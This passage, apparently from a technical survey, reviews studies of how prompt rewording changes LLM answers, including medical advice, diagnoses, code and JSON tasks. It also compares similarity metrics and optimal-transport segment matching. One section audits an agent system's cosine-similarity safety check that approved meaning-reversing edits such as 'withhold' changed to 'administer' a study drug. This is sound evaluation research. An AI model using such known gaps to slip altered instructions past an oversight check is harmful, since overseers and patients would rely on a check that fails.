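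These figures are only weak evidence about where meaning changes, because they count harmless rewording too. They are also averages over many summaries, so a rate of 0.14 could mean that a few words changed in every summary, or that one summary in seven was completely different and the rest were identical.

Showing that important content is especially vulnerable requires evidence that entities, numbers or conclusions are damaged more often than other content. Finding that most damaged answers have only one or two damaged segments would not be enough, because this can happen even when every segment is equally at risk. For example, if each of ten segments has an independent 10% chance of being damaged, about 65% of answers will contain damage, and 89% of those will have only one or two damaged segments.

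### Treatment advice after typos and changes of tone

Medical advice provides better evidence because researchers can check several decisions in one answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) edited patients' messages in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces and changes of tone. They used 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors health questions. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered in free text. Llama 3 8B then reduced each answer to three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or receive a resource such as a test or referral.

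The models sampled their answers at temperature 0.7, so some advice would have changed even without an edit. To allow for this, Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted the rate of change between repeated answers to the original message:

excess change = change rate after the edit − change rate on resampling

The table gives this excess in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both sets of cases.

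| Edit to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

All the figures except the 0.3 are statistically significant. Typos had about eight times as large an effect on advice about managing at home as on advice about tests. Part of this difference may come from the labels, because an answer such as "rest, and call your doctor if it gets worse" is hard to classify as a yes or no on home management. A slight rewording could change the label without changing the advice.

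The direction of the change also matters, because a switch towards managing at home means less care. Colourful language (a dramatic or emotional style) raised the rate of these switches by 6.5 points. Typos raised it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, so most of the extra changes in this decision after typos did not reduce care. Gourabathina and colleagues found no change in overall accuracy, even though some edits made wrongful reductions in care more common.

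They also tested whether models could name the correct diagnosis without a list of options, using 1,333 cases written mostly in the style of medical exams. Typos changed the main conclusion of some answers, lowering diagnostic accuracy by 6.5 to 7.5 points, depending on whether the model received the case as a written description, a conversation or a summary.

A change of tone may also change the meaning, however, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who sounds more distressed. To address this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, asked ten physicians to make the same three decisions. Each version of a case received about three judgements, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The study covered changes of tone and gender but not typos. The researchers then repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians'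 majority decision was the same before and after the edit.

The next table shows how the models' accuracy changed on those cases, in percentage points, averaged over two changes of tone and two of gender. The correct answer is the physicians' majority decision on the original case.

| Model | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
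| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The damage is again uneven, but the most fragile decision differs by model. MedGemma and Llama lost most on managing at home, GPT-4o on seeing a clinician, and DeepSeek on tests and referrals, so a list of fragile parts made for one model could be wrong for another. These are net changes, so some flips may have cancelled out in MedGemma's near-zero figures.

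The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on these cases, but they look stable partly because the selection removed every case in which their majority decision changed. The models' losses are more informative. They are consistent with *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which reports that models change treatment recommendations more than clinicians do when gender or style changes but the clinical content does not. Still, as Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge, an unchanged yes-or-no decision does not prove that two messages are clinically equivalent.

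### How often the chosen diagnosis changes

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) checked more directly whether rewordings were equivalent, but they studied single-letter answers. They tested 16 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 200 multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o-mini reworded each question in ten ways, such as replacing clinical terms with everyday language. Three natural language inference models, two language-model judges and a clinician checked the 2,000 rewordings, and 1,761 passed.

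The study defines three measures:

- **Variation sensitivity** is the share of a question's accepted rewordings that change the model's chosen option. The models' averages ranged from 0.07 to 0.17.
- **Confidence variation** is the average absolute change in the probability of the chosen option. It ranged from 0.04 to 0.09.
- **Worst-case instability** is the share of questions that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another. It ranged from 15% to 37%.

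For a question p with a set V(p) of accepted rewordings, the variation sensitivity of a model M is

S(p) = (1 / |V(p)|) × Σ 1[M(p) ≠ M(p′)]

where the sum runs over every rewording p′ in V(p). If one of nine rewordings turns a right answer into a wrong one, the question's sensitivity is 1/9, or about 0.11. The same question counts in full towards worst-case instability, which is why that measure gives much larger figures.

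Worst-case instability can make a weak model look robust. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest worst-case instability, 15% on MedQA questions, but it answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, so few of its answers could change from right to wrong. It changed its choice after 11% of rewordings. The 7-billion-parameter version did so after only 7%, yet its worst-case instability was higher, at 18%.

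Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes, and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones also changed many answers. Expanding or shortening abbreviations was less disruptive. Medical training did not consistently help the models. A model's confidence was a poor warning sign because it could stay about the same when the answer changed.

Two features of the setup affect how far these figures apply elsewhere. The main tests used compressed models that store each weight in about four bits. At 16-bit precision, the worst-case instability of Llama 3.1 8B on one of the two question sets fell from 20% to 12%. Alkaeed and colleagues also read the models' choices from the probabilities of the option letters, the kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues criticise. This scoring is probably less of a problem here, because every version kept the same options and the same cue for the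 answer.

### When the conclusion stays the same

In other tasks, the main result stays the same while the text around it changes. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave 50 programming problems to six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. They deleted words from the problems, replaced ordinary terms with technical ones, or swapped a key word such as "max" for "min". In half of the test conditions, they also replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral one.

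Ismailov and Asanova compared the models' written explanations before and after the edits, using the cosine distance between their embeddings (1 minus the cosine similarity). They treat a distance above about 0.30 as a noticeable difference. More than half of the explanations that changed by at least 0.30 came with code that still passed the original tests, so the explanation often changed noticeably without any detectable change in what the program did.

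This does not show that the code is robust to rewording, because many of the edits changed the task. One problem asked for the number of segments in a text and defined a segment as a run of non-space "characters". When an edit replaced "characters" with "phonemes" (units of sound), all six models still wrote code that split the text at spaces. That code passed the original tests but may have been wrong for the new prompt.

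The share of drifting explanations that came with working code is also close to the pass rate for all prompts with added jargon, which was 56% with the original function name and 46% with the neutral one. This suggests that the amount of drift in an explanation was a poor guide to whether the code had changed. Of the edits, changing the function name came closest to preserving meaning, and it moved the typical explanation by about 0.24. Some of that distance would probably have appeared without any edit, because the models sampled at temperature 0.7.

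*Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase* (Maiti and Chowdhury, 2026) provides a cleaner test because its paraphrases kept every requirement of the task. Eight open-weight models had to sort 4,000 news items into four topics, copy a supporting passage and three short phrases from each item, and return everything in JSON, a strict format that software can read. Each model answered three times with the original instructions and three times with each of three paraphrases.

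For seven of the eight models, the topic matched between the original and paraphrased instructions in 83% to 96% of cases. The format was less consistent. Qwen2.5 7B met all the output requirements for 50% of items with the original wording but for less than 1% with one of the paraphrases, though its topic still matched 94% of the time. Paraphrasing does not disrupt every model's format, since Mistral 7B met the requirements for 41% to 44% of items under all four wordings.

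The eighth model, Olmo-3 7B, had topic agreement of only 20% to 35%. Paraphrasing was probably not the main cause, because the model gave a consistent topic across three runs of the original prompt for only 34% of items.

Rewording a prompt can change just one part of an answer. For an item about golf, Qwen2.5 chose "Sports" and copied the same supporting passage under both wordings, but its list of three phrases changed. After the rewording, it kept "Ryder Cup" but replaced "America's worst days" and "team competition" with "US" and "golf". It also left out the brackets around the list, which made the JSON invalid and would have caused software that needed valid JSON to fail.

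Rewording may affect this task less than the medical ones because the right answer is clearer. Most of the words in a report about a golf tournament point to sport, so a small change in the instructions is unlikely to change the topic the model chooses. A decision about whether someone needs to see a doctor can be much closer, so a small change may be enough to reverse it.

### Missing counts

None of these studies counts how many entities, numbers, relations and conclusions change across a set of long answers. The 2025 patient-message study tracks three decisions per answer, while Alkaeed and colleagues track one letter. Maiti and Chowdhury asked for a topic, a supporting passage and three phrases, but report agreement only on the topic and on whether the output was valid. Their results therefore don't show how often the supporting evidence changes.

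Omissions are especially hard to distinguish from reversals. When Gourabathina and colleagues reduce free-text advice to yes or no, an answer that doesn't mention a clinic visit can get the same label as one that advises against it. Both answers may leave a patient without care, but a method that compares corresponding segments would have to treat them differently, because an omitted claim has no true counterpart in the new answer.

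In a direct test, annotators would split each answer to the unedited prompt into claims and look for each claim in the answer to the edited prompt. They would mark it as unchanged, missing, altered or reversed, and record whether it contained a number, a named entity or a conclusion. They would also need to compare repeated answers to the unedited prompt, since sampling alone can change claims. If claims containing numbers or conclusions changed more often than others after allowing for sampling, this would support the view that rewording does most damage to critical content.

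## What do whole-answer similarity scores detect and miss?

Comparing two answers claim by claim takes a lot of human work, so most studies of long outputs compute one similarity score for the whole answer. Many of these scores mainly reflect how many words changed, so a wrong dose or an added "not" may lower the score less than a faithful paraphrase does.

Suppose a model gives the 40-word answer in the first row below, and a reworded prompt then produces one of the other three.

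| Version | Text of the answer |
|---|---|
| Clean output | Mrs Lee had a heart attack in 2019. Her blood pressure was high today. She should take 75 mg of aspirin once a day. She should measure her blood pressure every morning and return to the clinic in two weeks. |
| Paraphrase | Today Mrs Lee has raised blood pressure. In 2019 she had a heart attack. She needs 75 mg of aspirin daily, a blood pressure reading each morning and another clinic visit in a fortnight. |
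| Changed dose | The clean output with "300 mg" in place of "75 mg" |
| Added "not" | The clean output with "She should not take 75 mg of aspirin once a day" |

The paraphrase gives the same advice. The third answer quadruples the dose, and the fourth tells Mrs Lee not to take the drug.

### Scores that count words

Exact match is 1 if two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. It suits single-letter or single-number answers, but all three variants score 0, so it cannot distinguish the paraphrase from the errors.

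The normalised edit rate counts the fewest word changes that turn one text into the other. One common version adjusts for length like this:

edit rate = (insertions + deletions + replacements) / length of the longer text

The changed dose needs one replacement, so its edit rate is 1/40. The paraphrase needs 27 edits, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

ROUGE-L rewards words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its recall form:

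ROUGE-L = LCS(h, r) / |r|

Here r is the reference text, h is the text under test, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. The results below use the clean output as the reference.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Changed dose | Added "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit rate (0 means identical) | 0.675 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
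| ROUGE-L (1 means every reference word is present in order) | 0.45 | 0.975 | 1 |

Both graded measures give the harmless answer the lowest similarity to the original. The answer with the added "not" gets a perfect ROUGE-L score because it keeps all 40 original words in order. A version of ROUGE-L that also penalises extra words would lower that score only to 0.99.

### Performance drop rate

ROUGE-L usually compares a summary with a reference written by a person. To measure the effect of rewording, researchers can score the clean and perturbed outputs against that reference and calculate the performance drop rate:

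PDR = 1 − (total score with perturbed prompts) / (total score with clean prompts)

*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) gives the measure in this form, with each total computed over a whole dataset. *PromptRobust* (2023), which introduced it, uses a relative measure because tasks are scored differently and models start from different scores. In Brittlebench, for example, the worst word-level edit lowered the scores of GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B by just over nine points each, which was 13% of GPT-5's clean score and 22% of Llama's.

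A negative rate means that the perturbed prompts produced better scores, so gains can offset losses in an average of several rates. For one model, Li and colleagues report rates of 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057 under three kinds of edit, without signs. These average 0.0026, but the reported average is 0.0012, which would be correct if the first two rates were negative.

The drop rate can be zero even if the answers contradict each other, because it doesn't compare them directly. Two summaries may each contain 30% of the reference's words, but not the same 30%. If the reference for Mrs Lee matched the clean output word for word, the drop rate would be 0.55 for the paraphrase, 0.025 for the changed dose and 0 for the added "not".

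### BERTScore and sentence embeddings

BERTScore tries to give credit for different words with similar meanings. A language model first computes an embedding for every token in its context. The software then finds, for each token in one text, the most similar token in the other, and averages these similarities:

R = (1 / |x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, êⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the reference x, and êⱼ is that of the j-th token in the other text. Precision, P, is the same calculation with the two texts swapped, and the final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Li and colleagues call this score Self-BERTScore when the two texts are a model's clean and perturbed outputs.

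This should raise the paraphrase's score, since "raised" can match "high" and "daily" can match "day". But it does little to reveal the changed dose. Suppose each of the 39 unchanged words scores 1 and the best match for "75" scores 0.6. The average is then 39.6/40, or 0.99, and even a match of 0 would leave it at 0.975. One variant of BERTScore gives rare words more weight, which could make a changed drug name affect the score more. It would do little to reveal an added or missing "not", because "not" is one of the most common words in English.

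Sentence embeddings represent a whole answer as one vector, so a single cosine similarity compares two answers. One wrong word changes the score only if it shifts the vector for the entire text.

These measures can give very different results. When Li and colleagues tested their own training method on medical summaries with the T5-base model, typos and deletions gave a drop rate of 0.32, but the edit rate was only 0.08 and Self-BERTScore was 0.13 below 1. With R3F, the drop rate was only 0.13, but the edit rate was 0.72 and Self-BERTScore was 0.66 below 1. Li and colleagues suggest that a high drop rate may partly reflect valid paraphrasing. That is hard to reconcile with the edit rate of 0.08, because paraphrasing would have changed the summaries more.

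They also combine the three measures in one "empirical risk":

E-Risk = 0.8 × (1 − Self-BERTScore) + 0.1 × |PDR| + 0.1 × edit rate

The heavy weight on BERTScore is meant to emphasise meaning. Whether it does depends on how much the score changes when a name, number or negation in the answer changes.

### Tests with changed names, numbers and negations

A useful score should fall when the meaning changes, and fall more than it does for a harmless edit. BERTScore often meets the first requirement but not the second. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compared machine translations with a human reference and then with a damaged copy of that reference, using 705 text segments in each of three language pairs. When the damage was an added or removed negation, BERTScore was higher for the damaged copy in only 5% of cases. But the average fall was 0.011, compared with 0.094 for scrambled and missing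 letters. Even the lowest level of letter damage lowered the score by 0.068, about six times as much as changing a negation.

Their result for names looks much worse, since references with swapped names got the higher BERTScore in 95% of cases, but this is probably not the rate at which BERTScore misses a wrong name. A measure that counts shared character sequences also rose, by 43 points on average, although replacing a name that the translation gets right should lower the overlap. A rise that large suggests that the rewritten references differed in some other way.

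Similarity scores do not reliably measure numerical changes, even in short sentences. *FinNuE* (2025) tested BERTScore on financial statements with altered figures. In the easiest test, BERTScore ranked the numerically closest version above the furthest one 92% of the time. It failed almost completely when the test compared changes across different statements, such as a 2% deviation in "revenue rose 50%" and the same deviation in "margins reached 15%". A single BERTScore threshold therefore does not correspond to the same size of numerical error in every statement.

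Sentence embeddings also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on retrieving text by its numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy was highest, at 0.62, for decimals such as 0.5, and was no better than guessing for four-digit integers.

Results vary more by model for negation. *Sentence Smith* (2025) found that reversing a sentence's polarity misled embedding models 29% of the time, compared with 10% for making it less specific. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in one long sentence about research grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

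### A safety check based on cosine similarity

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits an agent system that used cosine similarity to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The system raised an alarm if the score fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that broke the meaning. All scored at least 0.83, so none triggered the alarm. One edit, which changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", scored 0.96.

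A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem, because 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99, well within the range of the harmful edits. Frias measured the overlap with AUROC, which here is the probability that a faithful rewrite scores higher than a meaning-breaking edit. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the harmful edit always scores higher. In two sets of test items, AUROC was 0.43 and 0.44 for negations, but 0.16 and 0.07 for changed quantities. Weakening "must" to "should" gave 0.00 and 0.13. These results suggest that the changed dose for Mrs Lee would be harder to catch than the added "not".

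The main cause is the number of shared words. In Frias's test items, a reversal typically shared about 72% of its distinct words with the original, while a full faithful rewrite shared about 6%. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words, the two strongest of nine embedding configurations separated them well, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Embeddings can therefore carry information about a reversal, but differences in wording obscure it in ordinary text. Studies of prompt perturbation are open to this problem because models answer in free text, so their wording can vary freely.

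The audit covers one deployed system and small sets of items. Its balanced test had only ten pairs per condition, and one person labelled them. Its main result still fits the independent findings on numbers and negation.

Better training of the embeddings has helped only partly so far. *Focus On Facts* (2026) fine-tuned a model to ignore style and respond to factual changes. The gap between the scores of the faithful and false texts moved in the intended direction in 98.5% of test cases, but the faithful text ranked first in only 29%, because false texts with many of the same words usually still scored higher.

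### Entailment and language-model judges

The two-way entailment test for prompts also works on outputs, and it measures differences in meaning more directly than a similarity score does. If the classifier is right, it will find that Mrs Lee's original answer and its paraphrase entail each other, and that the other two variants contradict the original.

Requiring entailment in both directions is a strict test for long answers. If the perturbed output adds one correct detail, entailment fails in one direction, and the overall label does not show which sentence caused the failure. The classifier can also be wrong. Frias replaced the cosine check with an entailment model and got an AUROC of 0.83 on the first set of items but 0.53 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.71) on a second set, written separately. The method therefore did not transfer reliably, but this result is little evidence of how good the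 best classifiers are.

A language-model judge can check doses, negations and recommendations specifically if its rubric lists them. It is the most flexible whole-answer measure and probably the most likely to catch both errors in the example, but its result depends on the rubric. If the judge scores each answer separately for quality, it can give two incompatible treatment plans the same score, and the difference between the scores would then show no drift.

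### POSIX, ProSA and PBSS

Researchers have also built indices specifically for prompt variation. They combine results over many wordings, but each inherits the limits of the measure underneath.

POSIX, by Chatterjee and colleagues, uses the probability of whole responses. For N prompts with the same intent, let yⱼ be the model's response to prompt xⱼ, and Lⱼ its length in tokens. The index for one set of prompts is

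ψ = (1 / N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) × |log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)]|

Each term measures how much the probability of a response changes when the prompt that produced it is replaced with another. POSIX is the average of ψ over all sets. It can detect instability even when the written responses are identical, because a response may have a probability near 1 under one wording and be only slightly more likely than the alternatives under another.

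Dividing by length, however, can hide a local change. Suppose that in a 40-word answer, the original prompt gives "75" a probability of 0.6 and "300" a probability of 0.4, the perturbed prompt reverses these, and every other word keeps the same probability. Greedy decoding then changes the dose from 75 to 300. Counting each word as one token, ψ is ln(0.6/0.4) / 40, or about 0.01, which is far below typical values of the index.

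Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 20 misspelled versions of each prompt, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with new templates. For Llama 2 7B on MMLU, POSIX was 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for templates. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect on six of the eight models. Models tuned to follow instructions were often more sensitive than their base versions, and larger models were not reliably less sensitive. Adding one worked example usually helped, and it cut Llama 2 7B's POSIX for templates from 1.12 to 0.51.

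The template result probably partly reflects differences in format, a problem that Hua and colleagues also found with log-likelihood scoring. POSIX also requires access to token probabilities, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts. Chatterjee and colleagues generated only 5 tokens per response on MMLU and 30 on Alpaca, so their results describe short answers and the openings of longer ones.

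Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, work with marks instead of probabilities. Their PromptSensiScore takes every pair of wordings of the same question and averages the absolute difference in marks:

S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / (number of pairs)

The sum runs over all pairs of wordings, and Y(p) is the mark under wording p. With 12 wordings there are 66 pairs. If the model gets one wording wrong, 11 pairs disagree and S is 11/66, or 0.17. If it gets three wrong, 27 pairs disagree and S is 27/66, or 0.41. The overall score is the average of S over all questions. For right-or-wrong marks and 12 wordings, this score is about 2.2 times the prompt variance P from Brittlebench, so the two would rank models identically on the same data. Neither measure changes when one wrong answer replaces another.

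Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on four benchmarks. Llama 3 70B was the least sensitive to rewording, and adding one worked example to the prompt reduced sensitivity considerably. They conclude that larger models are more robust, but the evidence is mixed because Qwen1.5 models of very different sizes had similar sensitivity scores. On HumanEval, GPT-4o averaged 80% accuracy with a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama 3 8B averaged 55% with a sensitivity of 0.10. Models were also less sensitive on questions where they gave their chosen answer a high probability.

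GPT-4 scored answers to open-ended requests from 0 to 1. On AlpacaEval, whose requests are fairly simple, rewording changed the score by 0.01 to 0.04 on average. On the harder Arena Hard set, the change was about 0.25, nearly as large as the 0.275 difference between answers from Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Noise in GPT-4's scoring probably accounts for part of both figures, because random errors always add to an average of absolute differences.

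PBSS (Prompt-Based Semantic Shift) is the cosine distance between the sentence embeddings of two responses, averaged over pairs of wordings. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) applied it to ten tasks and five models, then extended the comparison to nine models. Average PBSS ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo 1.3B. It was generally higher for older and smaller models, and the pattern was similar with three embedding models.

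That agreement shows that the ranking of models does not depend on one embedding model, but the drift could still be in wording or style rather than meaning, since all three embedding models may respond to those. The study describes PBSS as a measure of how models say things, not what they say. Its example prompts also differ in more than wording. One asks for a "brief explanation" of a scan, and the other asks the model to walk a trainee through it, so a longer answer to the second would be reasonable. Half the responses were sampled at temperature 1.3, which adds variation unrelated to the rewording.

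### Comparing entities and claims

Another approach extracts the important content from each answer and compares only that. The simplest version compares entities and numbers. From Mrs Lee's clean output, software might extract "Mrs Lee", "2019", "75 mg", "aspirin" and "two weeks". The answer with the changed dose keeps four of the five. The paraphrase also keeps four, unless the software treats its "a fortnight" as the same as "two weeks". The answer with the added "not" keeps all five.

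Entity lists also omit the relations between items. If an answer recommends 75 mg of one drug and 5 mg of another, swapping the doses leaves the list unchanged.

Comparing claims avoids both problems. The clean output contains five claims, about the heart attack, today's blood pressure, aspirin, daily measurements and the return visit. An entailment model or a judge can check each one against the perturbed output and label it supported, contradicted or missing. The paraphrase should support all five. The changed dose and the added "not" should each contradict only the claim about aspirin, so the labels show which claim changed.

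Averaging the labels would bring back part of the original problem, because an answer with four of its five claims supported scores 0.8 whether the fifth concerns a drug or the date of a visit. Researchers can avoid this by reporting contradictions and omissions separately, or by giving some claims more weight. Li and colleagues propose extra weight for text with entities, numbers, relations or central statements, but they leave this to future work, and their experiments match segments between punctuation marks. Comparing only a few decisions chosen in advance, as the studies of patients' messages did, is simpler but ignores the rest of the answer.

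Extraction introduces its own errors. Software may miss a drug name, drop a "not" or a condition such as "if the pain returns", or attach a pronoun to the wrong person. It may also divide the same content into five claims in one answer and four in the other. Kim and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find names. They warn that it can miss some, and they excluded segments in which it found none. A drift study that counted answers with no detected names as unchanged would underestimate drift.

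Small errors in extracting claims add up. If software extracts each claim correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will extract all five claims correctly from both of two equivalent answers only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Up to 40% of faithful paraphrases could then appear to contain a change. Extracting claims only from the clean output and checking each against the full text of the perturbed output reduces the extractions from ten to five, which raises the chance that all are correct to 77%. This misses claims that appear only in the perturbed output, so finding those requires a second pass in the opposite direction. Running the same procedure on paraphrases that people have confirmed as faithful gives an estimate of how many reported changes are false alarms.

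## How does optimal transport compare two answers segment by segment?

Optimal transport matches two weighted sets of items so that the total weighted distance between them is as small as possible. If the items are the segments of a clean and a perturbed output, the matching shows which segments correspond and how far apart they are, so it can locate where an answer changed. Li and colleagues base S²R², their segment-level training method, on this idea. The matching works well when segments are reordered, but it can only detect differences that the segment embeddings capture, and its standard form handles missing and added segments badly.

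### From segments to a transport plan

Suppose a model's clean output gives a diagnosis, a dose and a prognosis, in that order. After a typo in the prompt, the model gives the same diagnosis, then the prognosis, then a different dose. The comparison takes six steps:

1. Split each answer into segments, which S²R² does at punctuation marks.
2. Compute one vector per segment. In S²R² this is the average of the hidden states of the segment's tokens.
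3. Set the cost of matching clean segment u with perturbed segment v to 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors: cᵤᵥ = 1 − cos(eᵤ, e′ᵥ).
4. Give every segment a weight, so that the weights in each answer add up to 1. With equal weights, each of the three segments here has 1/3.
5. Find the transport plan, the table of amounts Tᵤᵥ that matches all the weight in one answer to all the weight in the other at the lowest total cost.
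6. Add up the costs in each clean segment's row to get its drift.

In symbols, step 5 is

minimise Σᵤ Σᵥ Tᵤᵥ cᵤᵥ, subject to Σᵥ Tᵤᵥ = aᵤ, Σᵤ Tᵤᵥ = bᵥ and Tᵤᵥ ≥ 0

where aᵤ and bᵥ are the weights of the clean and perturbed segments. The drift in step 6 is

dᵤ = Σᵥ Tᵤᵥ cᵤᵥ

The costs in this table are made up for illustration.

| Clean segment | Perturbed diagnosis | Perturbed prognosis | Altered dose |
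|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Dose | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Prognosis | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The best plan matches each segment with its counterpart, at a cost of (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.05)/3 = 0.10. Matching by position would pair the dose with the prognosis and the prognosis with the altered dose, at a cost of (0.05 + 0.65 + 0.65)/3 = 0.45. Most of the 0.45 comes from the new order, not from a change in content.

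The segment drifts are 0.05/3 = 0.017 for the diagnosis, 0.20/3 = 0.067 for the dose and 0.017 for the prognosis. They add up to the total cost of 0.10, and two thirds of it comes from the dose.

### From words to sentences

Monge posed the transport problem in 1781. Computer-vision researchers later used it to compare images, under the name earth mover's distance. In *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015) applied it to word embeddings and called the result Word Mover's Distance. They credit Wan (2007) with an earlier method that compares larger pieces of text by splitting documents into subtopics and measuring the effort needed to turn one set into the other.

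Word Mover's Distance first drops stop words. Each remaining word gets a weight equal to its share of the text, and moving one word to another is measured by the straight-line distance between their vectors. "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" has no content words in common with "The President greets the press in Chicago", but the distance between them is 1.07, while "The band gave a concert in Japan" is 1.63 from the sentence about the President.

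When two texts differ in length, their words can't be matched one to one. "Obama speaks in Illinois" has three content words, each with a weight of 1/3, while the sentence about the President has four, each with a weight of 1/4, so part of each word's weight has to go to a second word. This raises the distance to 1.30.

Kusner and colleagues tested the measure by sorting documents into categories, and it beat all seven alternatives on six of eight datasets. But sorting by topic is much easier than noticing a changed fact. Stop-word lists usually include "not", so if stop words are removed before the distance is computed, adding a "not" to a sentence can leave the distance at zero.

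*Sentence Mover's Similarity* (Clark, Celikyilmaz and Smith, 2019) applies optimal transport to sentences instead of words. Each sentence's vector is the average of its word vectors, and its weight is its share of the words in the text. On machine-written news summaries, the sentence version correlated with human ratings at 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the word version and 0.12 for ROUGE-L. Even 0.26 is a weak correlation, and Clark and colleagues advise against replacing human evaluation with such scores.

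*MoverScore* (2019), by Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues, returned to comparing words and short phrases. It uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding text and gives rarer words more weight. On translations into English from seven languages, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.743, compared with 0.719 for BERTScore.

Zhao and colleagues also show that the two measures are closely related. BERTScore can match several words to the same counterpart, whereas transport must use up the weight of every word in both texts. This difference in matching had little effect when both measures used the same layer of the same language model. For German, the correlations were 0.688 with transport over word pairs and 0.681 with BERTScore's method, so most of the gain came from better embeddings.

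Nearest-counterpart matching would also be enough for the diagnosis, dose and prognosis, because each has a different nearest counterpart. The extra constraint matters when segments share one. If the clean output has two different warnings and the perturbed output has only one, that warning may be the nearest counterpart of both, but transport cannot assign its full weight to each.

It is less clear whether sentences or words are the better unit. Zhao and colleagues found that matching words worked better on translations than comparing whole-sentence vectors (0.743 against 0.667), the reverse of the result on news summaries. But each translation was a single sentence, so the sentence version had only one vector per side to compare. Zhao and colleagues suspect that combining many word vectors into one loses important information. S²R² may have the same problem, because it averages over every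 token in a segment, and a dose may be only one token.

Optimal transport is also used in robustness research to measure changes in test data. Liu, Li and colleagues, in *Stability Evaluation of Large Language Models via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, calculate the smallest change to a set of questions that raises a model's error rate to a chosen level, such as 50%. The change can rephrase questions or give some of them more weight. The method excludes a rephrasing if GPT-4 judges that it changes the question's meaning. Each model gets one stability score for a chosen balance between rephrasing and reweighting, and the ranking of models depends on that balance. Because the method compares sets of questions rather than segments of answers, it cannot show which part of an answer changed.

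### Stressing the worst segment

S²R² combines the segment drifts into a semantic loss, a number that training tries to reduce:

L = (1/U) × Σᵤ dᵤ + (1/β) × log Σᵤ exp(β dᵤ)

Here U is the number of clean segments. The first term is the average drift. The second is a smooth maximum, which approaches the largest drift as β grows, because the largest exponential then makes up nearly the whole sum. The smooth maximum gives every segment some weight, and β controls how unevenly the weight is spread. With an ordinary maximum, only the worst segment would count, and training could switch abruptly from one segment to another.

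Training adjusts the model according to the gradient of the loss, which shows how much the loss would change if each drift changed slightly. In the second term, segment u has a gradient weight of

exp(β dᵤ) / Σₖ exp(β dₖ)

For the three-segment example, this gives:

| β | Value of the smooth maximum | Diagnosis | Dose | Prognosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.146 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| 100 | 0.067 | 0.7% | 99% | 0.7% |

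The average-drift term still weights all three segments equally. With both terms, the dose gets 39% of the gradient weight at β = 10 and 66% at β = 100.

With β at 10, the smooth maximum is more than twice the largest drift. Even if all three drifts were zero, it would be ln(3)/10, or 0.110. This offset doesn't harm training, but it makes the value hard to interpret as a measure of drift.

The emphasis also weakens as answers get longer, because each drift includes the segment's weight. Suppose the answer has 12 equally weighted segments instead of three, with the same cost of 0.20 for the altered dose and 0.05 for everything else. The dose's drift falls from 0.067 to 0.017, the same as that of a harmless rewording in the three-segment answer. Its share of the smooth maximum's gradient falls from 99% to 24% with β at 100. With β at 10, its share is 9%, barely above the 8% of an equal split.

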